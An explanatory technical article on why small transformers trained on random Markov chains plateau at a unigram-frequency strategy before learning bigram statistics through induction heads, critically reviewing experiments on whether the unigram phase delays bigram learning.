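# Does learning single-token frequencies first delay in-context bigram learning in transformers?

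## The prediction task and the strategies that solve it partly or fully

Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, often learn in stages, with the error barely changing for a long stretch of training and then dropping suddenly. A small, well-studied example is a transformer learning to predict sequences from random Markov chains. Early on, the model learns a partly right rule, predicting each token (symbol) by how often it has appeared so far in the sequence. Only after a long plateau does it learn the right rule, which uses the tokens that followed earlier appearances of the current token. Does learning the easier rule delay the better one, or would the better one have come late anyway?

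### The task

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) built the task and raised the question in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. The work has two versions, a February 2024 preprint and the paper that Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. The versions differ in places, but the task and the strategies for solving it are the same in both.

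A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next token, or state, depends only on the current one. Row i of its transition table lists the probabilities of moving from state i to each of the k states, so every row sums to one. A two-state chain that moves from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.3 spends three quarters of its time in state 0 in the long run. This is the only share at which moves out of state 0 (0.75 × 0.1) balance moves into it (0.25 × 0.3). The long-run shares, 0.75 and 0.25, are the chain's stationary distribution.

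Edelman and colleagues draw a new table for every training sequence and generate 100 tokens from it. Most of their experiments use two or three states. They draw each row of the table independently from the flat Dirichlet distribution, under which every list of k probabilities that sums to one is equally likely. The first token comes from the chain's stationary distribution.

Because no table ever returns, the model gains nothing by storing a particular chain in its weights. It has to estimate the table from the current sequence. Adapting predictions to patterns in the input like this, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Drawing a fresh table each time matters because models can memorise a small, fixed set of chains. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained similar models on a fixed pool of ten-state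 chains. With fewer than about 94 chains in the pool, the models learned to recognise which chain they were seeing and recall its table, and they failed on chains from outside the pool.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all positions in the sequence. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is zero if that probability is one and grows to infinity as the probability approaches zero.

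### Three strategies

A model that has learned nothing can still follow the **uniform strategy** and give each state probability 1/k.

The **unigram strategy** gives token j the probability n_j / t, where n_j is the number of times j has appeared among the t tokens so far. It treats the tokens as independent draws and estimates the stationary distribution. A full Bayesian version would also account for which stationary distributions random tables tend to have, but these follow no simple formula when the number of states is finite.

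The **bigram strategy** uses only what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Call the current token i, let c_ij be the number of times j has followed i in this sequence, and let N_i be the number of transitions out of i so far. The probability of j is then

(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k).

In a post about the work, Edelman and colleagues work through a three-state example. In groups of five tokens, the sequence runs:

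10112 02110 11112

The sequence holds three 0s, nine 1s and three 2s, so the unigram strategy strongly favours 1 as the next token. The current token is a 2, and of the two earlier 2s, one was followed by 0 and the other by 1. The bigram counts for 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 1, 1 and 0. Adding one to each and dividing by 2 + 3 gives the last row below.

| Strategy | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | Loss if 0 comes next |
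|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Unigram | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Bigram | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

The actual next token was 0. The unigram strategy did worse than uniform guessing on this draw, but it does better over many draws. On the two-state chain above, given a sequence long enough to estimate everything well, the average loss is 0.69 for the uniform strategy, 0.56 for the unigram strategy and 0.40 for the bigram strategy. The unigram strategy always predicts state 0 with probability 0.75, but the true probability is 0.9 after a 0 and 0.3 after a 1. The unigram signal is this strategy's advantage over uniform guessing, which is 0.13 here. The signal tends to shrink with more states, since the stationary distribution of a random table approaches the uniform one as k grows.

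### Why the bigram formula is the best possible estimate

The model is given the sequence but not the table of transition probabilities. Let P_ij be the true probability of moving from token i to token j. When the current token is i, a prediction q has expected loss −Σ_j E[P_ij | sequence] log q_j, which is smallest when q_j = E[P_ij | sequence] for every j. The best prediction is therefore the average of all possible values of row i, each weighted by its probability given the sequence.

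A flat Dirichlet prior, which treats all rows as equally plausible before any data, makes that average easy to compute. Observing the counts c_i1 to c_ik multiplies the plausibility of a row (p_1, ..., p_k) by p_1 to the power c_i1, times p_2 to the power c_i2, and so on. The result is again a Dirichlet distribution, now with parameters c_ij + 1, and its mean is the bigram formula. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) derives the same estimate for chains that depend on any number of earlier tokens, and identifies the added one as Laplace smoothing. If the current token is new, all counts are zero and the formula returns 1/k. If the token has appeared many times, the added ones barely change the estimate. Without them, the example above would give state 2 a probability of zero, and the loss would be infinite if the next token were 2.

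According to the preprint, the formula is exactly optimal only if the first token is drawn uniformly. Edelman and colleagues draw it from the stationary distribution, so it carries a little extra information about the table. The difference between the formula's predictions and the optimal ones vanishes as the sequence grows.

The derivation also shows that the optimal strategy does not use the unigram strategy. Because the rows are independent, transitions out of other states give no information about row i, and overall token frequencies add nothing once the counts c_ij are known. This result depends on the prior. D'Angelo and colleagues also study a hierarchical prior, in which rows cluster around a shared base distribution. Under that prior, statistics from shorter contexts are informative, and the best predictor uses them.

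### How attention carries out each strategy

An attention layer moves information from earlier positions in a sequence to later ones. At position t, it computes a score for every position j up to t, converts the scores to weights with the softmax function (exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials), and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A score can depend on how far back j is, or on how well a vector computed from the content at j (the key) matches one computed at t (the query). The layer adds its output to the vector already at t, so later layers can use both.

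The unigram strategy needs almost none of this machinery. If all scores are equal, every position gets weight 1/t, and the average of the token vectors is the list of token frequencies. A freshly initialised model has scores near zero, so it already computes this average, and training only has to connect the average to the output. In a simplified attention-only transformer, Gibson and colleagues count four routes from input to prediction. At initialisation, three deliver token frequencies. The fourth predicts that the last token will repeat, and gradient descent quickly switches it off. In their full models, the first layer also weights all positions almost equally during the unigram phase, and the current token plays essentially no role.

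The bigram strategy takes two layers working together. Edelman and colleagues prove that two attention layers with one head each (a head is a single attention unit) are enough, by writing down the weights. Their construction gives each position three slots, each large enough to hold one token:

1. The first slot holds the position's own token from the start.
2. The first layer attends by distance alone, to the position one step back, and copies the token it finds there into the second slot. Each position now holds its own token and its predecessor.
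3. The second layer compares the current token with the second slot of every earlier position. Positions whose predecessor equals the current token get a high score and all others a low one. The layer averages the tokens at the high-scoring positions and writes the result into the third slot, which the output reads.

In the worked example, the current token is the 2 at position 15. The 0 at position 6 and the 1 at position 8 each follow a 2. The second layer splits its attention weight equally between these two positions, so it gives tokens 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each and token 2 a probability of 0.

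This circuit is a statistical induction head. The term "induction head" comes from Elhage and colleagues (2021). As *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) specifies it, an induction head has a simpler task, which is to predict B when the current symbol is A and the previous A was followed by B. The statistical version averages over all earlier occurrences of the current symbol, so it produces probabilities instead of a single guess.

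The averages the circuit returns are raw fractions, c_ij / N_i, without the added ones. D'Angelo and colleagues found two ways for the same circuit to add smoothing. If the sequence begins with a special start token, the second layer can give that token k times the weight of a single match and have it represent all states equally, which reproduces the add-one formula exactly. Without a start token, the layer can give each matching position e^β times the weight of a non-matching one. At β = 0 all positions count equally and the output is the unigram estimate, while a very large β gives the raw bigram fractions. In the worked example, a weight ratio of 10 to 1 gives about 0.38, 0.53 and 0.09. Their trained models used whichever method was available, so a well-trained model can still partly use the unigram estimate as a substitute for proper smoothing.

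A one-layer transformer can carry out the bigram strategy on long sequences only if it is large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that the size of a one-layer transformer that solves the plain induction task (heads times embedding dimension times bits of precision) must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. With two layers, growth with the logarithm of the length is enough. In their hard case, the answer is one of many independent bits, and a marker comes just before it. A single layer scores each position by its own content and location, so the score cannot depend on whether a neighbour holds the marker. The bound also applies to bigram counting, because the marker appears only once before the end, and so averaging over all occurrences gives the same answer as copying after the latest one. A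 bound of this kind guarantees little at a length of 100 tokens, but at that length Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer models for about eight times as long as their two-layer ones and saw no notable improvement beyond the unigram strategy.

Each layer of the circuit improves prediction little without the other. If the second layer starts attending to positions with matching predecessors while the first still attends uniformly, the second slot holds a blend of all tokens so far, and the comparison yields only a faint signal. If the first layer copies predecessors perfectly while the second attends uniformly, the copied tokens go unused and the output is token frequencies again. This mutual dependence could explain why the bigram solution appears late, even if the unigram strategy does not delay it. Edelman and colleagues analyse the dependence in a minimal model that reduces the two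 layers to one matrix and one vector.

### Simplicity bias

Learning unigrams before bigrams is an instance of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to fit simpler patterns before more complex ones. Papers define "simple" differently, and *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), an early statement of the idea, acknowledged that the correct measure was unclear. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* treats a solution as simple if a few hidden units or attention heads can express it, and uniform pooling by one head fits that description better than two coordinated heads do. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) ranks patterns by statistical order, with averages before correlations, and proves that token n-gram frequencies are the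 counterpart for text. This ranking applies to the Markov task only by analogy, because the paper measures frequencies across a whole training set. In the Markov task, every state is equally common across the training set, and the model must compute new frequencies for each sequence. *Position* (2026) cautions that networks may actually favour patterns that occur often, and that simple patterns may just happen to be frequent. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where the bias locks in a misleading shortcut and others where it keeps a network from relying on complex but unreliable cues. On any of these readings, simplicity bias is a claim about the order of learning. The claim that the simple pattern also delays the complex one is stronger and causal, and testing it requires a comparison with training data that lacks the simple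 pattern.

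## Checking that the plateau is the unigram strategy

A loss curve can flatten for many reasons, including a badly chosen learning rate. Three checks can help show whether a model on a plateau is using the unigram strategy, and each catches mistakes that the others miss. One can compare the model's loss with the loss of each strategy, then compare their predictions, and then look at where the model's attention goes.

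### The run to compare against

Edelman and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no other layers. Its hidden size is 16, meaning that each position in the sequence carries a vector of 16 numbers. Each training step uses a batch of 64 sequences, each 100 tokens long. The optimiser is AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.00003. Most runs last about 125,000 sequences, or roughly 2,000 steps. Each took under ten minutes on one GeForce GTX 1650 Ti, a small consumer graphics card. The preprint and the NeurIPS paper give the same settings for this model.

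Anyone repeating the run should check the learning rate carefully. AdamW typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 2,000 steps at 0.00003 shift it by about 0.06 at most. Whether this is enough to build a sharp attention pattern depends on the initial size of the weights and embeddings. Starting from the published code is safer than starting from the list of settings.

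With three states, the untrained model predicts almost uniformly. The loss soon drops, then barely improves for a long stretch. At around 92,000 sequences it drops again, and it ends close to the best possible value.

### Comparing the loss

The first check is to run each strategy on a large set of fresh test sequences and draw its average loss as a horizontal line on the plot of the model's loss. If the model uses the unigram strategy, its loss should plateau at the unigram line. For two-state chains whose transition-matrix rows are drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution, the lines for long sequences are at about 0.69 (uniform), 0.56 (unigram) and 0.48 (bigram).

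Edelman and colleagues instead plot the KL divergence from the true next-token probabilities p to the model's predictions q. This is the sum of p_j log(p_j / q_j) over all tokens j, and it is zero when p and q agree. It equals the cross-entropy loss minus the part that no model could avoid, so the three lines move down to about 0.21, 0.08 and 0 and keep the same spacing.

The lines also depend on position in the sequence, because there are few tokens to count at early positions. Edelman and colleagues measure all outputs at the last token, while the training loss averages over all positions. A line is comparable to a curve only if both use the same positions.

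In their runs, the loss plateaus at the level expected from the unigram strategy. This is good evidence that the model is using that strategy, but it is not conclusive. A model whose predictions lie partway between uniform guessing and the bigram strategy can have exactly the same average loss without using the unigram strategy.

The method also works on other tasks if the score of a partial strategy can be calculated. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) applies it to sentences from an artificial grammar. The early loss of its GPT-2-style transformers closely matches the value calculated for a model that uses only the last few tokens and cannot identify which grammar rule produced them. To explain a later stage, the paper adds probing, which tests what information a model's internal activations contain.

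### Comparing the predictions

The second check compares each saved version of the model with each strategy by averaging the KL divergence from the strategy's prediction to the model's over the same set of many test sequences. A half-learned bigram strategy with the same loss as the unigram strategy would fail this check, because its individual predictions would differ from the unigram strategy's.

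In the runs of Edelman and colleagues, the model's distance to the uniform strategy starts at zero. Its distance to the unigram strategy then falls close to zero, stays low throughout the plateau, and rises again at the final drop in loss, while the distance to the bigram strategy falls. The bigram distance also falls somewhat early in training, so the check depends on which strategy is closest, and by how much.

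The bigram reference should be the add-one formula rather than the chain's true probabilities, which a model cannot determine from a finite sequence. For unigrams, Gibson and colleagues also add one to each token count, which avoids the infinite losses that raw counts can give.

This check works poorly when two strategies make nearly the same predictions. With eight states, the stationary distribution is usually close to uniform, and Edelman and colleagues needed sequences of 200 tokens before they could see the unigram phase. A rough calculation shows why 100 tokens were too few. Knowing the stationary distribution exactly would lower the loss by only about 0.05 compared with uniform guessing. But the model has to estimate the distribution, and sampling error in the raw frequencies adds about (k − 1) / 2n to the loss for k states and n tokens. That is 0.035 at 100 tokens and 0.018 at 200,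 so doubling the length raises the net advantage over uniform guessing from about 0.01 to about 0.03.

The preprint's caption describes the eight-state problem as a small difference between unigrams and bigrams. The NeurIPS caption changes this to a small difference between unigrams and uniform guessing, which fits the calculation. A plateau came before the final drop at both lengths, so a plateau alone is not enough to identify the strategy behind it.

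Shuffling the tokens before the last one is an extra test that takes little compute. The unigram strategy's prediction should not change, because it uses only token counts, but the bigram strategy's prediction usually will. This test cannot distinguish the unigram strategy from uniform guessing, which also ignores order, but it can show that a model has begun to use token pairs.

### Looking at the attention

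Attention maps show which positions each layer draws on, which is evidence about how a model computes its predictions. Edelman and colleagues show maps for one fixed sequence after about 3,000, 92,000 and 121,000 training sequences. Attention starts out uniform. The last map shows the statistical induction head in both layers, a pattern that forms during the final drop in loss.

The weights start to change while the loss is still on its plateau. In the two-state run, the first layer's position weights already have a faint pattern after 64,000 sequences, with values of a few hundredths compared with about one at the end.

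A nearly uniform attention map in the second layer does not prove that this layer has learned nothing. The second layer computes its attention from the first layer's output, so its map can change sharply even if its own weights barely move.

Uniform attention is not specific to the unigram strategy either. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer models of many sizes on 30-state chains. Models that had memorised a small set of training chains attended uniformly over the whole sequence, and models too small to learn either the chains or a general method attended mostly uniformly. The induction head pattern appeared only in models that could predict new chains.

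A first layer that attends to the previous token also doesn't show which strategy a model uses. Gibson and colleagues found this pattern both in models that used the bigram strategy and in models that used token pairs to recognise a memorised chain. Only the second layer distinguished them, because its attention was selective in the models using the bigram strategy and diffuse in those recognising chains. A model can also make bigram predictions without an induction head. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second layer to attend uniformly, sufficiently wide models still learned to predict new chains from token pairs, because their MLP layers (small feedforward networks placed after attention) could do the computation instead.

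Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence than looking at its attention maps. Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average over a batch, then measured how much the predictions changed. During the unigram phase, the predictions depended mainly on the route from the first attention layer through the first MLP layer to the output. This supports the interpretation of the uniform attention map by showing that the model depends on the pooled frequencies.

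### Ruling out accidents of one run

Edelman and colleagues repeated the three-state run with ten random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the training data. Every run had the same two drops, so the phases do not depend on a particular seed. The drops came at somewhat different times, though, and averaging the runs would turn a sudden drop into a slope, so it is better to check each run separately.

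By contrast, the one-layer models never got notably below the unigram line in training on about a million sequences. This held with and without MLP layers and with two ways of encoding position. The training run was eight times the usual length according to the captions in both versions, but ten times according to the main text of the NeurIPS paper. The plotted axis matches the captions.

Failure to leave a plateau is weaker evidence without theoretical support. In the preprint, models with one head per layer did not get past the bigram level on trigram data, where the next token depends on the previous two. The NeurIPS paper cites later work showing that one head per layer can work if training is long enough. For the one-layer model, the size bound from Sanford and colleagues provides some theoretical support.

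Adding MLP layers to the two-layer model made the curves slightly noisier but didn't change the order of the phases. With three heads per layer and 200-token sequences, the models also learned trigrams, passing through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram phases in that order. The plateau's match with the unigram line is therefore less likely to be a coincidence, because the models plateau at several levels that the simpler strategies predict. The trigram runs used a learning rate of 0.03, a thousand times that of the bigram runs, so the timing of the two sets of runs can't be compared.

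Another check tests the trained model separately on two kinds of chain. In a unigram-only chain, every row of the transition table is the same, so token frequencies are all a model needs to predict the next token. In a doubly stochastic chain, all states are equally common in the long run, so frequencies don't help. A model on the unigram plateau should do well on unigram-only chains and no better than guessing on doubly stochastic ones. It may do slightly worse than guessing, since chance variation in the counts misleads it. Edelman and colleagues track both losses during training for the transformer and the minimal model. On ordinary chains, the loss of both models falls quickly to the unigram level.

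The minimal model behaves differently in the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, it spends little if any time at the unigram solution, even though it can represent that solution. In the NeurIPS version, Edelman and colleagues add a softmax to the first layer and start all weights at zero, and they report two stages like those of the transformer. Whether a visible unigram plateau appears can therefore depend on the architecture and the starting weights as well as the task.

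### Replications with other models

Two later studies found the same learning order with different settings. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied chains in which the next token depends on two or three earlier ones. Gibson and colleagues again used ordinary Markov chains, but with more states and a larger model. The table lists each study's main settings.

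| Study | Data | Sequence length | Model | Optimiser and learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Bigram, 2 or 3 states | 100 | Two attention layers, width 16 | AdamW, 0.00003 | 64 |
| Varre and colleagues | Trigram, 5 states | 32 | Two simplified attention layers, width 5 | Adam, 0.01 | 128 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Bigram, 10 states | 256 | Two attention and two MLP layers, width 64 | AdamW, 0.001 | 128 |

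In the trigram runs of Varre and colleagues, both first-layer heads attend uniformly at first. On the next plateau, both attend to the previous token. Finally, one head shifts to the token two steps back. When each token depends on one more earlier token, the runs have plateaus at the unigram, bigram and trigram loss lines. The pattern also appeared in standard attention-only transformers with three states, with both fixed and learned embeddings. This evidence comes from loss lines and attention maps, so it is less direct than a comparison of predictions.

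The same study also found an exception in a trigram model with added MLP layers, where the bigram plateau disappeared but the unigram plateau remained. A single head learned to attend to the previous two tokens at once, so the model went straight from unigrams to trigrams. This suggests that a model need not stop at every simpler strategy before learning the full one.

Gibson and colleagues compared predictions directly, averaging the KL divergence over all positions in the sequence. Early in training, their models were closest to the unigram strategy for essentially every number of training chains. With many chains, they then jumped to the bigram strategy at a time that did not depend on the number of chains. At 94 chains, near the boundary with memorisation, some of 64 seeds jumped early and others had not jumped after 50,000 steps, so a unigram phase does not determine what the model learns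 next. With ten states, several predictors based on single-token frequencies are also close to uniform guessing, so the distances should be interpreted as cautiously as in the eight-state runs.

### From order to cause

The phases would appear in the same order even if the unigram strategy did not affect bigram learning. If the two attention layers needed about 90,000 sequences to form an induction head, whatever else the model learned, the model would still use token frequencies in the meantime. Its loss curve, predictions and attention maps could look just like those of a model in which the unigram strategy had delayed bigram learning. Distinguishing the two cases requires training on data without a unigram signal.

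## Removing the unigram signal from the training data

Training only on doubly stochastic chains, where all states are equally common, removes the reward for the unigram strategy but keeps it for the bigram strategy. If a model then learns bigrams sooner, the unigram signal may have been slowing it down.

Edelman and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments, one in the preprint and a different one in the NeurIPS paper. In both, models learned bigrams faster when the data had less unigram signal. The NeurIPS experiment is much better evidence of a delay, but it lacks a control to rule out other causes.

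### What removal does to the losses

Take a two-state chain that stays in state 0 with probability 0.9 and in state 1 with probability 0.6. In the long run it spends 0.8 of its time in state 0. On a long sequence, where each strategy has good estimates, the average losses in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) are:

- Uniform: ln 2 = 0.693.
- Unigram: −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500.
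- Bigram: the loss is 0.325 after a 0 and 0.673 after a 1, and the average is 0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.673 = 0.395.

Raising the second staying probability to 0.9 as well makes the chain symmetric, so it spends half its time in each state. The unigram strategy then predicts 0.5 for both states, as uniform guessing does, while the bigram strategy has a loss of 0.325 after either state.

| Staying probabilities | Uniform | Unigram | Bigram | Gain of unigram over uniform | Gain of bigram over unigram |
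|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.395 | 0.193 | 0.106 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |

The change removes the unigram signal, but it also more than triples what a model gains by moving from unigrams to bigrams. A larger gain usually means a stronger gradient, so a model could learn bigrams faster on the second chain even if the unigram strategy had not delayed learning on the first.

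Part of the increase comes from the choice of example, because the next token depends more on the current one in the second chain. In the first chain, the probability of state 0 is 0.9 after a 0 and 0.4 after a 1, a difference of 0.5. In the second, the difference is 0.8. A symmetric chain with a difference of 0.5 stays in its current state with probability 0.75. Its bigram loss is 0.562, so the gain from bigrams is 0.131, much closer to the first chain's 0.106.

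On average across random chains, too, removing the unigram signal mostly shifts the possible gain to the bigram strategy. When both rows come from a flat Dirichlet distribution, the unigram strategy gains about 0.13 nats over uniform guessing, and the bigram strategy gains another 0.08. When the chain is symmetric and its staying probability is uniformly random, the unigram strategy gains nothing and the bigram strategy gains 0.19. The total possible gain is about the same in both cases, 0.21 and 0.19 nats.

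### Experiment one: a family of two-state chains

In the preprint, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on a family of distributions over two-state chains. At one end of the family, token frequencies are nearly useless. At the other, they are nearly all a model needs. A number p between 0 and 1 sets the position in the family, and the recipe for one chain is:

1. Draw x uniformly between 0 and 1.
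2. Compute μ = x + p(1 − 2x). This equals x when p = 0 and 1 − x when p = 1.
3. Draw y uniformly from the range μ − 0.2 to μ + 0.2. Replace a value below 0 with 0 and a value above 1 with 1.
4. Call one of the two numbers x and y a and the other b, in random order, and build the transition table from a and b.

They tested every model on the original distribution. Models trained with little unigram signal learned faster and did not stay long on a plateau.

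The printed recipe appears to reverse the effect of p. The appendix gives the table the rows (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b). At p = 0, a and b are nearly equal, so the rows are nearly the same and unigrams are close to optimal. But the figure's colour scale uses 0 for useless unigrams and 1 for optimal ones. The preprint's proofs write the second row as (1 − b, b), which gives a nearly symmetric chain at p = 0 and nearly equal rows at p = 1, matching the colours. The printed table is therefore probably a mistake, although the colour scale could also show 1 − p. In a replication, computing the unigram loss would show which end is which. The rest of this discussion uses the version that matches the colours.

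The main problem with the experiment is that the dependence between tokens changes together with the unigram signal. The probability of state 0 is a after a 0 and 1 − b after a 1, so the rows differ by a + b − 1. Without the random noise in step 3, this equals

(1 − p)(2x − 1).

The size of the difference averages 0.5 at p = 0, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 1. When the difference is small, the gain from bigrams is roughly half its square, so the gain falls faster than the difference. Without the noise, the average gain is 0.19 nats at p = 0. At p = 1 only the noise makes the rows differ, and the gain is below 0.01. Near p = 1, learning bigrams therefore lowers the loss by almost nothing, and a model would learn them slowly with or without interference from the unigram strategy. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this small gain from the effect of interference.

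The noise also means that neither end is pure. At p = 0, step 3 cuts y to exactly 1 in about one chain in twenty, so one state always transitions to itself. Such a chain, started from its stationary distribution, repeats a single token for the whole sequence, and the unigram strategy predicts it almost perfectly. These chains and the milder imbalances in the others leave an average unigram signal of roughly 0.06 nats, nearly half of the 0.13 in the original distribution. If the runs followed the printed recipe, the fastest runs reduced the unigram signal but did not remove it.

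The family also excludes the original distribution. At p = 0.5, μ is always 0.5, so y falls between 0.3 and 0.7, whereas the original distribution lets both rows take any value. The family's runs can show a trend, but none of them measures how long the original task would take without its unigram signal and with everything else unchanged.

### Experiment two: adding unigram-only chains

The NeurIPS paper replaces this experiment with a cleaner one. Edelman and colleagues trained one group of three-state models only on doubly stochastic chains, drawn uniformly from all such chains, and a second group on a random mixture of 75% doubly stochastic chains and 25% unigram-only chains. They tested both groups on the original distribution, which contains every kind of chain.

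The horizontal axis of their plot counts only the doubly stochastic sequences that a model has trained on. At any point on the axis, the mixture models have therefore trained on a third more data in total than the models trained only on doubly stochastic chains. By the end of the plot, at 125,000 doubly stochastic sequences, the mixture models have trained on about 167,000 sequences. They still converged later than the other group, but had a slightly lower loss after converging.

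The text around the plot does not fully match it. The main text still describes distributions "in between" useless and optimal unigrams, which fits the preprint's family of distributions better than a comparison of two training sets. The appendix calls one curve a training loss and the other a test loss. But the plot's title and the end of the same appendix passage indicate that both curves show test loss on the original distribution, and they are comparable only if that is true.

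According to the paper, most of its main-text experiments use one random seed. Edelman and colleagues give stronger evidence in their blog post, where they ran ten seeds, plotted the mean loss with 95% confidence intervals, and used the same doubly stochastic sequences in both groups for each seed. The mixture again converged later and ended at a somewhat lower loss. But the post describes chains with four states, while the paper's appendix describes three. Either they ran the comparison at both sizes, in which case the result holds for both, or one description is wrong.

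The confidence intervals are for the average loss at each point in training, not for the length of the delay. Subtracting the times at which the two runs for each seed make their final drop would measure the delay more directly and give an interval for it. Because the two runs share their doubly stochastic sequences, this would also remove some of the variation between seeds.

A useful loss threshold for defining the drop has to be below the unigram strategy's loss. On the original distribution, a mixture model that has learned the unigram strategy has a lower loss than a model that still guesses uniformly, so the mixture group can be ahead for part of training and fall behind only when the other group learns bigrams. Measuring the distance between the model's predictions and the bigram strategy's would be better than using a threshold.

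Anyone repeating the experiment also needs a way to draw doubly stochastic tables. If the rows are drawn independently, the columns almost never sum to one. Rescaling rows and columns in turn until both sum to one produces a doubly stochastic table, but not one drawn uniformly. A simple way to sample uniformly is to draw all rows except the last from the flat Dirichlet distribution, set the last row to whatever makes the columns sum to one, and start again if any entry is negative. About half of the attempts succeed with three states, and about a fifth with four. The first token should come from the stationary distribution, which is uniform here, because any other start could make some states more common early in the sequence.

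### Does the partial solution help, hinder or do neither?

Edelman and colleagues ask whether the unigram solution helps the model to converge or is just a by-product of training. In their blog post, they add that it might be a "stumbling block". All three possibilities were plausible beforehand. The unigram solution could help because a model that has learned to pool tokens and connect the result to its output has already built some of what an induction head needs. They cite theoretical work by Abbe and colleagues (2023) in which simple partial solutions speed up learning, and contrast it with the Markov task, where the unigram solution seems to lead the model away from the right one.

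Experiment two is better evidence on this question than experiment one because it doesn't remove useful training data. In experiment one, moving towards optimal unigrams replaces chains that have strong dependence between tokens with chains that have little. In experiment two, the mixture models are trained on just as many doubly stochastic sequences, with the same dependence, plus the unigram-only sequences. If these extra sequences had no effect, the mixture models would converge at the same point on the axis. They converged later, so the extra sequences slowed learning.

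This result is strong evidence that unigram-only data does not speed up bigram learning in this setting. It is weaker evidence that learning the unigram strategy delays learning the bigram strategy, because the unigram-only sequences also change other things about training. The abstract's wording, that the unigram solution "may delay" the bigram one, fits the evidence better than the figure caption's "Unigrams slow down optimization".

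### What else the mixture changes

The best possible predictor differs between the two training sets. A two-state doubly stochastic chain has only one unknown, the probability of staying, which is the same in both states. The best estimate therefore pools the transitions from both states and equals (number of stays + 1) / (number of transitions + 2). With more states, the requirement that columns sum to one still links the rows, so transitions out of one state carry some information about the others. This is not true of the original distribution, where the rows are independent.

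For the mixture, the best predictor must also estimate how likely it is that each kind of chain produced the sequence. It computes one prediction for a doubly stochastic chain and another for a unigram-only chain, then averages them using those probabilities as weights. The mixture models could have converged later because this predictor is harder to learn.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. An induction head also works on unigram-only chains, because the tokens that follow the current one have the same long-run frequencies as all tokens, though it has fewer observations for each estimate. With k states and n tokens, sampling error adds about k(k − 1) / 2n to the loss of the bigram strategy, k times as much as for the unigram strategy. For three states and 100 tokens, the added losses are 0.03 and 0.01 nats. Recognising unigram-only chains therefore lowers the loss by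 about 0.02 nats on a quarter of the sequences, or 0.005 on average. Learning bigrams lowers it by about 0.16 nats on average over the whole mixture. A model could get most of the benefit from an induction head without learning to tell the two kinds of chain apart.

The make-up of each batch is a more serious concern. If both groups used the standard batch of 64 sequences, a mixture batch has on average 48 doubly stochastic sequences and 16 unigram-only ones. The mixture lowers the average gain from bigrams from about 0.22 nats to 0.16 and raises the average gain from the unigram strategy from zero to about 0.07. A model needs about 1,950 updates to see 125,000 doubly stochastic sequences without the mixture, and about 2,600 with it.

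Under plain gradient descent, these differences would roughly cancel, because the doubly stochastic sequences contribute three quarters as much to each update and there are four thirds as many updates. But the transformers were trained with AdamW, which divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the gradients from both kinds of sequence shrink and grow together, AdamW largely undoes the dilution, and the extra updates should put the mixture models ahead. If the unigram-only sequences mainly add large or noisy gradients, AdamW takes smaller steps in the direction that builds the induction head, which would cause a delay even if the unigram strategy itself did no harm.

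Mixing in other data does not always delay learning as it did in experiment two. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) trained models to learn several classes of function from examples in the input, and these models left the plateau sooner than models trained on a single class. But each of those classes requires the model to learn a function from its context, and progress on one may well carry over to another. A unigram-only chain requires only counting, so there is less to carry over.

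The slightly lower final loss of the mixture models has at least two possible causes. They trained for a third more updates, and comparing the groups after equal numbers of updates would show how much that matters. They also saw sequences in which some tokens were much more common than others. Such sequences are common in the original distribution, but models trained only on doubly stochastic chains never see a chain with uneven long-run frequencies, which could put them at a disadvantage. The unigram-only data therefore slowed bigram learning without raising the final loss.

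Neither group trained on the original distribution. In ordinary chains, each sequence contains both signals, and improving on unigrams for that sequence means using its bigrams. In the mixture, the two signals come from different sequences. Experiment two shows that adding sequences with only a unigram signal slows learning, but it does not measure how much of the plateau on ordinary chains is due to their own unigram signal.

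### Controls that would settle more

The most useful missing control would replace the 25% unigram-only chains with sequences of tokens drawn independently and uniformly at random. These sequences would dilute the batch by the same amount and also give an induction head nothing to find, but their token frequencies would carry no signal. If they caused the same delay, the unigram signal would not be the cause, whereas little or no delay would greatly strengthen the evidence that it is. Edelman and colleagues do not report this control, and it does not appear to have been published elsewhere.

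Other comparisons would test more specific explanations:

| Change to experiment two | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Add 25% uniform random sequences instead of unigram-only chains | Whether any uninformative data causes the delay |
| Train on doubly stochastic chains alone, with 48 per batch | Whether having fewer useful sequences in each update matters |
| Give all unigram-only chains the same uneven frequencies | Whether the delay needs frequencies that the model must count afresh in each sequence |
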